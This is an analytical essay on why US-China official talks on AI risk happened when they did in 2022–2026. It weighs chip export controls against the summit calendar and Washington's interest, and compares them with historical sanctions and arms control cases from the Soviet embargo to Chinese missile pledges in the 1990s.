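Beijing was still interested in AI governance that week. The Greek news site Liberal (2025) reported that two days after Busan, at the APEC summit in nearby Gyeongju, Xi said the World AI Cooperation Organization could set rules. Trump had already flown home. Xi may have preferred an audience that would not argue with him, but he is at least as likely to have seen no point in raising AI rules with a president who disliked them.

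The G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 could help show whether the calendar or the November chip rule matters more. If the calendar matters most, the two governments will probably announce something more on AI there, even with the rule still in force. If the rule has hardened Beijing's position, they will probably announce little on AI, or Beijing will probably ask for changes to the rule first.

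### Washington's lack of interest in 2025

The US and Chinese governments held no talks on AI risk for about sixteen months after Trump took office in January 2025, mainly because Washington did not want them. The gap therefore provides almost no evidence about Beijing's willingness to negotiate. If Washington was never going to agree to a meeting that year, a year without talks was almost certain whichever of the three claims is true, so the gap barely changes their probabilities.

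Beijing's behaviour towards official talks is informative only from October 2022 to January 2025 and again from the spring of 2026, because Washington was not asking for talks in between. BIS blocked the H20 in April 2025 and extended its controls to subsidiaries that September, and Beijing offered nothing on AI risk after either step. Without a US request for talks, this is not good evidence that the controls hardened Beijing's position or that pressure failed.

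Washington's attitude changed quickly that spring. David Sacks finished his term as the White House's AI adviser in March, Mythos appeared in April, and by May Bessent was the main American voice on AI in the talks with China. Before the Beijing summit, a White House official said the administration wanted to "open up a conversation" about AI, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Washington and Beijing agreed in May to start a dialogue, within weeks of the change, as one would expect if Washington had been the obstacle.

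Washington's reluctance cannot explain 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration wanted more than it got, both in Geneva and on nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and the state of relations

Beijing sometimes stops talks to punish Washington, and it may say why. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks on AI, it suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

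Beijing was willing to make one set of security talks depend on an unrelated dispute, and it wanted Washington to know. Chip controls had by then been in force for 21 months, and Beijing is not known to have suspended any AI talks over them. If Chinese leaders had wanted to use the AI channel to punish Washington for the controls, they had a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because no second AI meeting was scheduled, so Beijing had nothing to suspend and could simply let the matter drop.

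The Taiwan dispute may also help explain why there was no second round in 2024. The Foreign Ministry had just broken off one dialogue and would have found it awkward to schedule another on a related subject. However, none of the American participants has offered this explanation. Poor relations also did not prevent the two presidents from agreeing on the nuclear sentence in Lima four months after the suspension, even though Beijing had refused to discuss nuclear weapons.

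AI talks also survived disputes in 2026. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese firms to a list of companies that it says support China's military, and Beijing put export controls on two American rare earth companies. In July Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI developers. On 8 September three American security agencies accused several of those developers of copying American models on an industrial scale.

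China's Commerce Ministry answered the U.S. allegations of AI distillation the next day by accusing Washington of a "monopoly on computing power", according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). That comes close to a complaint about chips. In the same answer, the ministry said China was still willing to hold government talks on AI on the basis of equality, and officials met in New York eleven days later.

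The state of US-China relations explains more when judged by whether the trade truce held than by the number of disputes in a given month. The truce kept the presidents meeting, and those meetings produced the AI agreements. But the truce began at Busan, and nothing on AI risk followed for six months, so at most the truce made the talks possible.

### Standing and the experts

Chinese leaders want to help write the world's AI rules. This would give them a reason to join talks in which they have equal standing and to resist American proposals, with or without US chip controls.

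In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him, Guo criticised "fearmongering". *China Daily* objected to who had drafted the companies' plan, comparing it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for curbing Chinese AI "through technological barriers". Amodei has long lobbied for tighter chip controls, so Beijing had little reason to trust his proposal to slow down. This reaction is some of the better public evidence for the claim that chip controls hardened Beijing's position, although it concerns a company's proposal and not an offer from the US government.

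Beijing also signalled a condition for the talks. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that often reflects official thinking, wrote that Washington must prove that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" discussions could take place (*China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The account added that all participants must jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". That phrase could well refer to chip controls, but the demand for proof is about equal treatment. Officials met three weeks later without any sign that Washington had supplied the proof.

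Beijing's wish for international standing is constant, so it cannot explain when talks took place. It may explain why China's Foreign Ministry formally announced the May agreement, although the White House did not, and why the ministry calls the dialogue part of global governance.

Chinese experts were interested in talks before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have created that interest. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS have run a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts, on AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander say that it helped lay the groundwork for Geneva. They wrote for Brookings on the same subject, so they may overrate the dialogue's influence, but its starting date is not in doubt. But four years of unofficial meetings did not produce official talks until Biden and Xi agreed to them.

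Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but rank them differently. Xiao thinks the main obstacles to progress are political rather than technical. She writes that researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry attending a safety meeting could make future travel harder.

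Unofficial meetings can also damage trust. The Chinese request for access to Mythos came from a think tank representative, not the government, on the margins of a Carnegie meeting in Singapore. According to Highload, the news alarmed the White House's National Security Council, and some officials took it as proof that Beijing would use any channel to get American technology.

### The calendar and Washington together

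None of these causes explains the whole record alone, but the summit calendar and Washington's interest together explain much more of it. The table lists the seven meetings between the presidents since the first chip controls.

| Meeting | Latest change in chip controls | Did Washington want something on AI risk? | Result on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali, November 2022 | Tightened | No sign of it | None |
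| Woodside, November 2023 | Tightened | Yes | Agreement to hold talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened a year earlier | Yes | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| Busan, October 2025 | Loosened that day | No | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Loosened | Yes, though not in writing | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | Loosened in January, small tightening in June | Yes | Dialogue and incident channel |
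| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened | Yes | Human control of major military operations, by Bessent's account |

The presidents' meetings produced some result on AI risk whenever Washington wanted something on the issue, and none when it didn't. There was no similar pattern with the chip controls, since results followed both tightening and loosening.

With only seven meetings, it is easy to find a rule that fits them all after the fact. Washington's interest is also hard to judge separately from the result, because officials talk more about a subject once they have an agreement to present. The Beijing meeting is the most doubtful case. Trump was hesitant about guardrails, so "partly" would also be a reasonable entry in that row.

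The two causes also don't explain how far Beijing went. When the presidents met at Woodside, Washington wanted the nuclear sentence, but Beijing agreed only to talks. A year later it accepted the sentence. Something changed on the Chinese side, perhaps a calculation about Trump, a softer view of nuclear diplomacy or a response to the narrower wording. Chips could in principle have been the reason, although BIS issued no major round of controls between the two meetings.

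The controls have been in force at all seven meetings, so the table can't show an effect that was the same each time. If they made Beijing stop one step lower on the scale at every meeting, refusing checkable limits that it would otherwise have considered, the results would follow the same pattern as if the controls had no effect. Ruling this out would require a comparison with official AI risk talks from before October 2022, and there were none. The closest is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began when most Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, but its participants could not commit either government to anything.

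## Embargoes and arms control from the Soviet Union to Iran

Older disputes can provide some of the comparisons missing from the record on AI. For decades before 2022, governments put economic pressure on rivals, and several of those rivals negotiated over weapons while under that pressure.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 174 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. A case counted as a success if the government partly reached its goal with substantial help from sanctions (3 × 3), but not if it got everything it wanted mainly for other reasons (4 × 2).

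Cases with several goals or phases are counted more than once, which gives 204 entries, and 34 per cent of them were successes. The success rate was 51 per cent for modest demands, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 30 per cent for weakening a rival's military or changing a major policy. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between friendly countries and in 19 per cent (nine of 48) between antagonists. Seven of those nine successes involved armed force or the threat of it.

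Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to expect less from sanctions on very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic, a description that closely fits China. They also warn against tightening sanctions step by step, as BIS has done with the chip controls since 2022, because this gives the target time to adjust. But their scores rest on their own judgment, and their statistical tests only modestly support the finding about friends and enemies.

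The political scientist Robert Pape thought the success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and nothing else explained it better. Five cases met these criteria. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 others, and that the target had made no real concession in eight. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and could not decide on three.

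Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The earlier edition had credited economic sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and threatened Greece with a naval demonstration. Other corrections depend on what counts as a concession. Hufbauer and colleagues give their highest score to American pressure on Taiwan to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel in the 1970s. Pape counts it as a failure because Taiwan promised to stop and then carried on. An AI agreement without a way of checking compliance would raise the same problem.

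Pape re-examined only the successes, so his recount could lower the success rate but not raise it. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, debated him in the journal *International Security*, in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Many scholars have since taken a position between the two. According to Bapat et al., recent research has convinced many of them that sanctions can influence a target under identifiable conditions.

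### Why adversaries concede least

Daniel Drezner, a specialist in economic pressure, offers a reason for the poor results between enemies. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, treats sanctions as a game in which both governments weigh the cost of a deadlock now against the disputes they expect later. A country that gives in to an ally loses little beyond the issue itself. A country that gives in to an adversary may hand over something the adversary can use in the next dispute, and gains a reputation for yielding. In simplified form, a target concedes when:

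cost of continued sanctions > cost of conceding now + (chance of further disputes × damage that conceding does in those disputes)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sanctions would do 15 units of harm to the target, while conceding would do 10 now and another 20 if further disputes followed. An ally that sees a 10 per cent chance of further disputes expects 12 units of harm from conceding, so it concedes. An adversary that sees an 80 per cent chance expects 26, so it refuses.

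The same expectation makes the sanctioning government more eager to use sanctions, because it also cares more about weakening an adversary than an ally. The Center on National Security quotes Drezner's summary of the paradox, which is that governments are most eager to impose sanctions where they are least likely to win significant concessions.

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reports that statistical tests strongly supported the model. The book adds case studies of Russia's pressure on the other former Soviet republics and of American efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in both Koreas. It opens with two contrasting episodes. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product without getting it out of Kuwait. In 1991 and 1992, the United States delayed and then refused $10 billion in loan guarantees, which got a new Israeli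 government to freeze the building of new settlements.

Drezner expects even an adversary to make moderate concessions when sanctions hurt it much more than the sender, and minor ones when the gap is small. China's rare earth restrictions narrowed that gap in 2025, so by his reasoning Washington could then expect smaller concessions from Beijing than when China had no effective way to retaliate.

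### Demands, relief and time

Averages across a century include many disputes unlike the one over chips. The cases below all involve arms control, or pressure on a rival during arms control talks.

| Case | What the government applying pressure wanted | Relief on offer | Time taken | Score from Hufbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western technology embargo on the Soviet bloc, from 1948 | To deny Moscow strategic goods | None tied to arms talks | 24 years until the first strategic arms agreements | 6 |
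| Jackson–Vanik amendment, 1975 | Freer emigration from the Soviet Union | Lower tariffs and US government credits | Moscow refused within two weeks | 8 |
| NATO missile decision, 1979 | Limits on Soviet medium-range missiles, later their removal | Fewer NATO missiles, later none | Eight years | Not an economic sanction |
| Iran, UN sanctions from 2006 | A halt to uranium enrichment | Suspension of the sanctions | Almost nine years | 4 for US sanctions up to 2007 |
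| Libya, from 1978 | An end to terrorism and, later, to weapons programmes | Lifting of sanctions | About 25 years | 12 |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | An end to its nuclear weapons programme | Two power reactors and fuel oil | Under two years | 9 |
| North Korea, from 2002 | The same | Aid and better relations, at times | No success by 2007 | 1 |

### The technology embargo and SALT

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the embargo that the United States and its allies ran through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom's members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc because they could strengthen its armed forces. Hufbauer and colleagues think that denying certain components and technology held back particular Soviet weapons but hurt the Soviet economy much less than mismanagement at home did.

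The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow opened in November 1969, more than 20 years into the embargo. On 26 May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Moscow signed both while the embargo was still in force, and Western governments kept it until 1994.

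The timing is consistent with both the separation claim and the idea that a rival negotiates once it has caught up. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1969 it had nearly closed the gap. Seth Center similarly attributes Beijing's greater readiness to discuss AI dangers in 2026 to the confidence it had gained from capable models.

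A supporter of the pressure claim could point instead to missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted American proposals to limit it. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly backed an American system that would probably have been better than the Soviet one, and in 1972 Moscow accepted limits. The American lead may well have helped, but it was in the weapons under negotiation, and Washington also offered to restrict its own system. The embargo may have helped to preserve that lead, but nobody can say by how much.

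### Moscow turns down a trade agreement and keeps negotiating on arms

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The same year Moscow put a prohibitive exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to emigrate. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes how Senator Henry Jackson responded with an amendment that made the lower tariffs and American credits Moscow wanted conditional on freer emigration.

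Secretary of State Henry Kissinger tried to soften this open linkage by reaching a private, informal agreement with Jackson in October 1974. The agreement was based on assurances about emigration that Kissinger said Moscow had given. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to Kissinger about the agreement on 26 October, and the Soviet news agency TASS published the letter on 18 December. According to a Soviet record in the University of Maryland digital archive, Kissinger learned of the publication over breakfast with a Soviet diplomat. He angrily complained that Moscow should have warned him, since the letter could defeat all the legislation on the Soviet Union that Congress was still debating.

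Congress passed the law anyway, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 3 January 1975. On 14 January Kissinger announced that Moscow would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force. He told reporters the reason was American interference in Soviet internal affairs, according to the catalogue entry for Michigan State University Libraries' *Henry Kissinger tells a press conference that the Soviets have pulled out* (1975).

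But the relief on offer was also small and uncertain. Congress had capped new government credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million, and JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* reports a letter in which more than 100 Soviet Jews blamed this limit, rather than the amendment, for the pact's repudiation. The lower tariffs would have begun with an 18-month trial, during which the president could withdraw them, according to JTA's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*. A document in the Ford Library shows that either house of Congress could also have vetoed the agreement within 90 legislative days. Senator Clifford Case theorized that a struggle within the Soviet leadership had caused the repudiation.

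Moscow continued arms control negotiations. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) dates the Vladivostok summit to November 1974, between Gromyko's letter and the Soviet refusal. Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed there on equal ceilings for long-range missiles and bombers. The two countries signed a second SALT treaty in June 1979, with the amendment still in force. Within hours of Kissinger's announcement, TASS even expressed hope for normal commercial ties, JTA's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed* reported.

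So Moscow hardened its position on the issue that Washington had linked, but negotiated on the one it had not. This gives some support to the American decision to keep chips out of the 2024 Geneva talks on AI risk. It also suggests a risk in publicly making chip sales conditional on safety commitments, since a government that might accept a quiet exchange can feel obliged to refuse an open one.

Jackson's supporters can reply that the Soviet Union later let many more Jews leave. Emigration fell in the mid-1970s, peaked in 1979, collapsed in the early 1980s and recovered under Mikhail Gorbachev, all while the amendment stayed in force. Hufbauer and colleagues give the case full marks for the outcome but two out of four for the sanctions' contribution, which puts it just below their threshold for success.

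### Missiles for missiles

The strongest precedent for the pressure claim is NATO's 1979 decision to deploy missiles in Europe, which involved no embargo. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983. At the same time, it offered Moscow a way to avoid this through talks on limiting this class of weapon.

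Formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel NATO's missiles if Moscow scrapped all of its own in that class. Moscow refused, hoping protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, after West Germany's parliament approved the deployment and the first missiles arrived.

The two sides resumed negotiations in March 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites. The treaty would be at the top of the five-step scale for Beijing's willingness, where a country accepts a limit that others can check.

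In late 1983 the policy seemed to have hardened Moscow's refusal, but four years later it looked like a success. The chip controls were four years old in October 2026, so a defender of the pressure claim can argue that it is too early to judge them. But the Soviet Union changed leaders between 1983 and 1987, and Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. He could get NATO's missiles removed by giving up the SS-20s, but the missiles do not explain why he was so much more willing to bargain than his predecessors.

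The embargo on the Soviet Union also grew stricter during these talks. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington restricted grain and technology exports in 1980. In December 1981, a month after the Geneva talks opened, it added sanctions over martial law in Poland that hit a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Hufbauer and colleagues score the Afghanistan measures at two and the Polish ones at one, close to the bottom of the scale. Moscow kept negotiating despite both and left only when the missiles arrived.

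The INF case supports Chris McGuire's argument about an American lead more than it supports chip controls. The American missiles threatened Moscow directly, and Washington was ready to destroy them if Moscow destroyed its own. American AI models could in principle give Washington similar leverage, but only if Beijing came to fear them and Washington offered to hold them back. The chip controls threaten China's growth in AI and include no such offer.

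### Iran, Libya and North Korea

Iran comes closest to a clear test of economic pressure followed by a verifiable agreement. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. When Iran did not, the Council imposed sanctions and promised to suspend them if Iran complied. Iran responded by building more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. Hufbauer and colleagues, writing in 2007, thought that export restrictions had slowed the programme by years but that sanctions could no longer coerce a government once it had made a nuclear capability its overriding goal.

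Much heavier sanctions on oil and banks followed in 2012. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to improve the economy and relations with other countries, as president. Iran accepted an interim deal that November and a full one in July 2015. Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, agreed to strict limits on its enrichment level and the size of its stock, and admitted more inspectors. In exchange it got relief from the oil and banking sanctions.

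Supporters of pressure can fairly claim that oil sanctions made the 2015 Iran nuclear deal possible. But the deal also required a concession from Washington, which had long demanded that Iran stop all enrichment and began to accept some in secret talks. The effects of the sanctions and the concession are hard to separate because Iran had meanwhile built the centrifuges it then bargained with. China's equivalent would be a larger domestic chip industry, which would give Beijing more to concede and less need for relief from the controls.

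Washington left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Drezner, in *How not to sanction*, finds that these imposed crippling costs on Iran but produced no observable concession. Washington's demands were broader than before, and it had just withdrawn the relief it had promised Iran.

Libya gave in to more than one demand. In 1999 it handed over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the UN immediately suspended its sanctions. In December 2003 it renounced its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its own sanctions the next year. Hufbauer and colleagues think the promise of relief became an important incentive. But Libya had approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, as American troops were about to invade Iraq, so armed force may have mattered as much. Pape would probably not have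 credited sanctions for the weapons decision, though the 1999 handover is harder to explain by force.

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and plant that could give it plutonium, in return for a US promise to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil. That June, Washington had been preparing for UN sanctions and considering an attack, so Hufbauer and colleagues record the threat of force alongside the economic pressure. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, even though the countries then putting pressure on it accounted for most of its foreign trade.

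South Korea, an American ally, is an example of Drezner's contrast. It gave up its plans to reprocess nuclear fuel in 1975–76, within about a year of American and Canadian pressure, and Hufbauer and colleagues give the case their highest score.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Iran, Libya and North Korea all faced clear demands. UN resolutions required Iran to suspend enrichment, and Libya knew which suspects it had to hand over. Drezner's slides for an MIT seminar list a well-defined demand first among his conditions for successful sanctions, followed by costs for the target's elite, support from institutions, no rival power willing to make up the losses, and little expectation of future conflict.

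The chip controls do not meet the first condition. BIS did not impose them to obtain talks, and it has not named any AI risk commitment that would lead it to lift them. Even if Beijing had accepted every American safety proposal in Geneva in 2024, it would have had no reason to expect access to any restricted chips.

Pape calls such a policy a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to keep a rival's military from improving. He distinguishes it from economic sanctions, which inflict economic pain to make a government change its behaviour. He considers such an embargo "not contingent, and therefore not coercive", and would leave it out of any count of sanctions. By that definition, the success rates of Hufbauer and colleagues, and his own much lower one, are little evidence of whether the chip controls led Beijing to negotiate. A strategic embargo can slow a rival as intended without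 affecting what the rival will negotiate.

The controls could still affect Beijing's willingness to negotiate as a side effect, and the Soviet embargo is the better guide here. It suggests that a rival can tolerate a strategic embargo for decades and negotiate on arms for its own reasons. The comparison is limited, though, because Moscow built its missiles mostly from its own resources, so the embargo did not determine what it could bring to the SALT talks. China trains many of its best AI models on American chips, so the embargoed good is much more closely tied to the subject of the talks. Beijing therefore has more reason than Moscow did to see a proposed limit on AI and a refusal to sell chips as parts of one policy, as the hardening claim supposes.

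Compliance with an AI agreement is also harder to check. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, which let Moscow accept limits in 1972 without admitting inspectors. Satellites cannot count AI models or see what they can do, so an agreement on the models' abilities would need the kind of access that Moscow did not grant until 1987.

Unlike any of these older cases, American sanctions on Chinese companies over missile sales in the 1990s combined a Chinese target, a stated demand and a promise of relief.

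## China under American sanctions for missile sales, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s Washington withheld satellites and computers from China and said it wanted limits on Chinese missile sales in return for lifting the restrictions. Beijing promised such limits in 1992, 1994 and 2000, each time in exchange for sanctions relief.

China's rocket business gave Washington this leverage. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, a state company, had offered to launch foreign customers' satellites since 1986. Most of the satellites came from American makers such as Hughes, so a launch usually needed a US export licence. According to Shirley Kan's chronology for the Congressional Research Service, *China* (2003), Congress suspended the satellite exports in February 1990 to punish Beijing for the Tiananmen crackdown, but let the president waive the suspension in the national interest. Presidents George H.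 W. Bush and Bill Clinton could therefore allow or block exports one project at a time, and they issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects.

Washington wanted China to follow the limit set by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Category I covers complete missiles, their major subsystems and the plants that make them, and Category II covers components and materials. The main dispute was over China's M-11. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) gives its range as 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload. Beijing said that this put the missile under the limit. Washington replied that it would fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload.

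### The 1991 sanctions and the 1992 pledge

On 30 April 1991 Bush refused a licence for American parts in the Dongfanghong-3, a Chinese communications satellite. He announced stronger measures that spring, after his officials concluded that Chinese companies had sent M-11 technology to Pakistan. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China* (Fitzwater 1991) lists limits on sales of high-performance computers, an end to satellite waivers, and sanctions on the firms involved, including China Great Wall. Fitzwater had stated Washington's purpose in April, when he described talks "aimed at encouraging China to observe internationally accepted guidelines" on missile exports.

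Secretary of State James Baker held back a second reward, a visit that Beijing had wanted for about a year. In October 1991 he was still delaying the trip over Chinese missile sales to Syria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baker Visit to China on Hold* (1991). When he went in November, Chinese officials told him that they would abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) only if Washington lifted its ban on computers and satellite parts, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. So Beijing itself proposed limiting its weapons sales in return for American technology. No Chinese official is known to have made a comparable offer on AI risk and chips.

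The exchange then stalled for two months. Beijing was unwilling to put its pledge in writing, and American senators complained that China was still selling dangerous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). On 1 February 1992 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker the pledge in a letter. Three weeks later his ministry said publicly that China would follow the MTCR's guidelines and parameters once Washington lifted the sanctions. Washington lifted them on 23 March.

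The US government was unsure how to describe its decision to lift the sanctions. On 25 March, *U.S. Lifts Missile Sanctions on China* (Morse, 1992), an official news story, called it "a show of American good faith". The next day the government replaced the story with a version in which Morse wrote that Washington had lifted the sanctions "in return for" China's commitment. Baker (1992) told a House subcommittee that the commitment was "real progress -- but progress we must monitor very closely".

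### Fighters for Taiwan and the five-power talks

In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing regarded the sale as a breach of a 1982 American promise to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, and responded by leaving talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on limiting arms sales, mainly to the Middle East. Wolfsthal adds that Beijing also had a military reason, because China's air force consisted mostly of ageing copies of Soviet aircraft and the F-16s would have put Taiwan's well ahead.

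According to Kan, China may have shipped M-11 missiles or related technology to Pakistan in November 1992, possibly in retaliation for the US sale of F-16s to Taiwan. Wolfsthal thinks Beijing may have deliberately broken its pledge on missile exports to make Washington cancel that sale. Chinese officials denied a breach and refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan in detail unless Washington reversed its decision on the F-16s. Both governments went ahead with their sales.

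China's 1992 walkout is the clearest case in the decade of an American action driving Beijing out of arms talks, but that action was a weapons sale to Taiwan. Washington's refusal to export satellites and computers a year earlier had led to negotiations. In July 2024 Beijing again suspended arms control consultations over Taiwan, not over chips. China also gave up fairly little by leaving in 1992, because it had never wanted the five powers to discuss missiles. The case would better support the claim that chip controls hardened Beijing's position if Chinese leaders came to see the controls as they see arms sales to Taiwan. Xi's description of the right to development as a red line, at Lima in 2024, is slight evidence of such a shift.

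### The 1993 sanctions and the 1994 joint statement

On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration concluded that China had sent M-11 equipment, though not complete missiles, to Pakistan. It imposed two years of Category II sanctions on 11 Chinese defence and aerospace organisations, including China Great Wall. American companies objected at once. Norman Augustine, chairman of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Al Gore that the sanctions made American firms look like "an unreliable supplier". The State Department held that the sanctions covered all satellites, while the Commerce Department held that they covered none.

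In January 1994 the White House exempted some commercial satellites, which allowed three export licences. It asked for nothing in return, and Wolfsthal saw no noticeable effect on Chinese attitudes or behaviour. In January 2026 Washington similarly offered the H200 chip without any condition on AI risk.

According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), American officials told Beijing in 1993 that they could waive the sanctions if the two sides reached a comprehensive missile agreement. Real negotiations began only in September 1994, and on 4 October Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Qian signed a joint statement. Under it, Washington would first take the measures needed to lift the August 1993 sanctions. China would then refrain from exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least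 300 kilometres.

China's main concession was the word "inherently". It made the ban depend on a missile's energy rather than its advertised range, so a seller could not avoid the ban by quoting the range with a heavy payload. The ban was also stricter than the MTCR, under which members only presume that they will refuse such exports.

In their remarks after the signing, Christopher and Qian (1994, *The US and China*) gave different histories of the same bargain. Christopher presented lifting the sanctions as the first step in an exchange. Qian said that the American sanctions had prevented a settlement in 1991, and that China made its commitment in March 1992 after Washington lifted them. The order of events fits both accounts, which helped Beijing because Washington had to move first, so Chinese officials could make a concession without appearing to yield to pressure.

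The statement had weaknesses that mattered later. Christopher called the ban "global and verifiable", but the text provided for no inspections, and Chinese officials never said publicly that the ban covered the M-11. The new promise was about missiles, whereas the 1993 sanctions had punished a sale of missile equipment. The MTCR controls parts through its Annex, which lists the items to which members apply the Guidelines. The State Department wrote in a 1996 fact sheet that China had accepted both the Guidelines and the Annex. However, according to a Senate committee report cited in Kan (2015), *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the Guidelines.

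### Iran and the nuclear trade agreement, 1997

Washington and Beijing concluded a civilian nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but Washington had not made the certifications about China's conduct that it needed to use it. Beijing took several steps in 1996 and 1997 that made certification more likely. In May 1996 it promised to supply only those nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards. It issued rules on nuclear exports in September 1997. In October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of governments that coordinates such rules, and promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

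In October 1997, President Jiang Zemin made the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese president in 12 years. The joint statement of 29 October, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-China Summit* (1997), presents nuclear trade as a mutual interest and says each country had "taken the steps necessary" to implement the 1985 agreement. Clinton issued the certifications in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

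The Iran promise seems to have held better than the ones on missiles. Kan's summary of American intelligence reports lists Chinese nuclear and missile technology going to Pakistan but only missile technology going to Iran. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in 2004 that Chinese entities "remain involved with nuclear and missile programs in Pakistan and Iran", but he could have meant nuclear work in one country and missiles in the other. Beijing had promised only to start nothing new, which is easier than ending an existing business. The state visit also gave Beijing a reason, unrelated to reactors, to agree.

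### The pledge of November 2000

Washington next tried a larger offer. In March 1998 a National Security Council official proposed supporting China's entry to the MTCR, waiving the Tiananmen sanctions for all future satellite launches and allowing more launches if Beijing cooperated further on missiles. At the Beijing summit that June, China declined to join the MTCR and said it was "actively studying" the question.

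Beijing may have seen little reason to make concessions for American satellites, because it was already getting them. In February Clinton had approved the sale of a Loral satellite that the company called the most powerful China had ever bought. Beijing also had reason to doubt that Clinton could keep his side of a deal. In April *The New York Times* reported that prosecutors were investigating whether Loral and Hughes, while studying failed launches, had helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded by returning satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department, which stopped processing licences for China in February 2000.

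Nine months later, on 21 November 2000, the two governments made another exchange, this time in separate statements. The Chinese statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), said that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Beijing also promised to publish a list of missile-related goods that Chinese companies could not export without a licence. The list would include dual-use items, which addressed the gap over parts. The Chinese statement did not mention sanctions or satellites.

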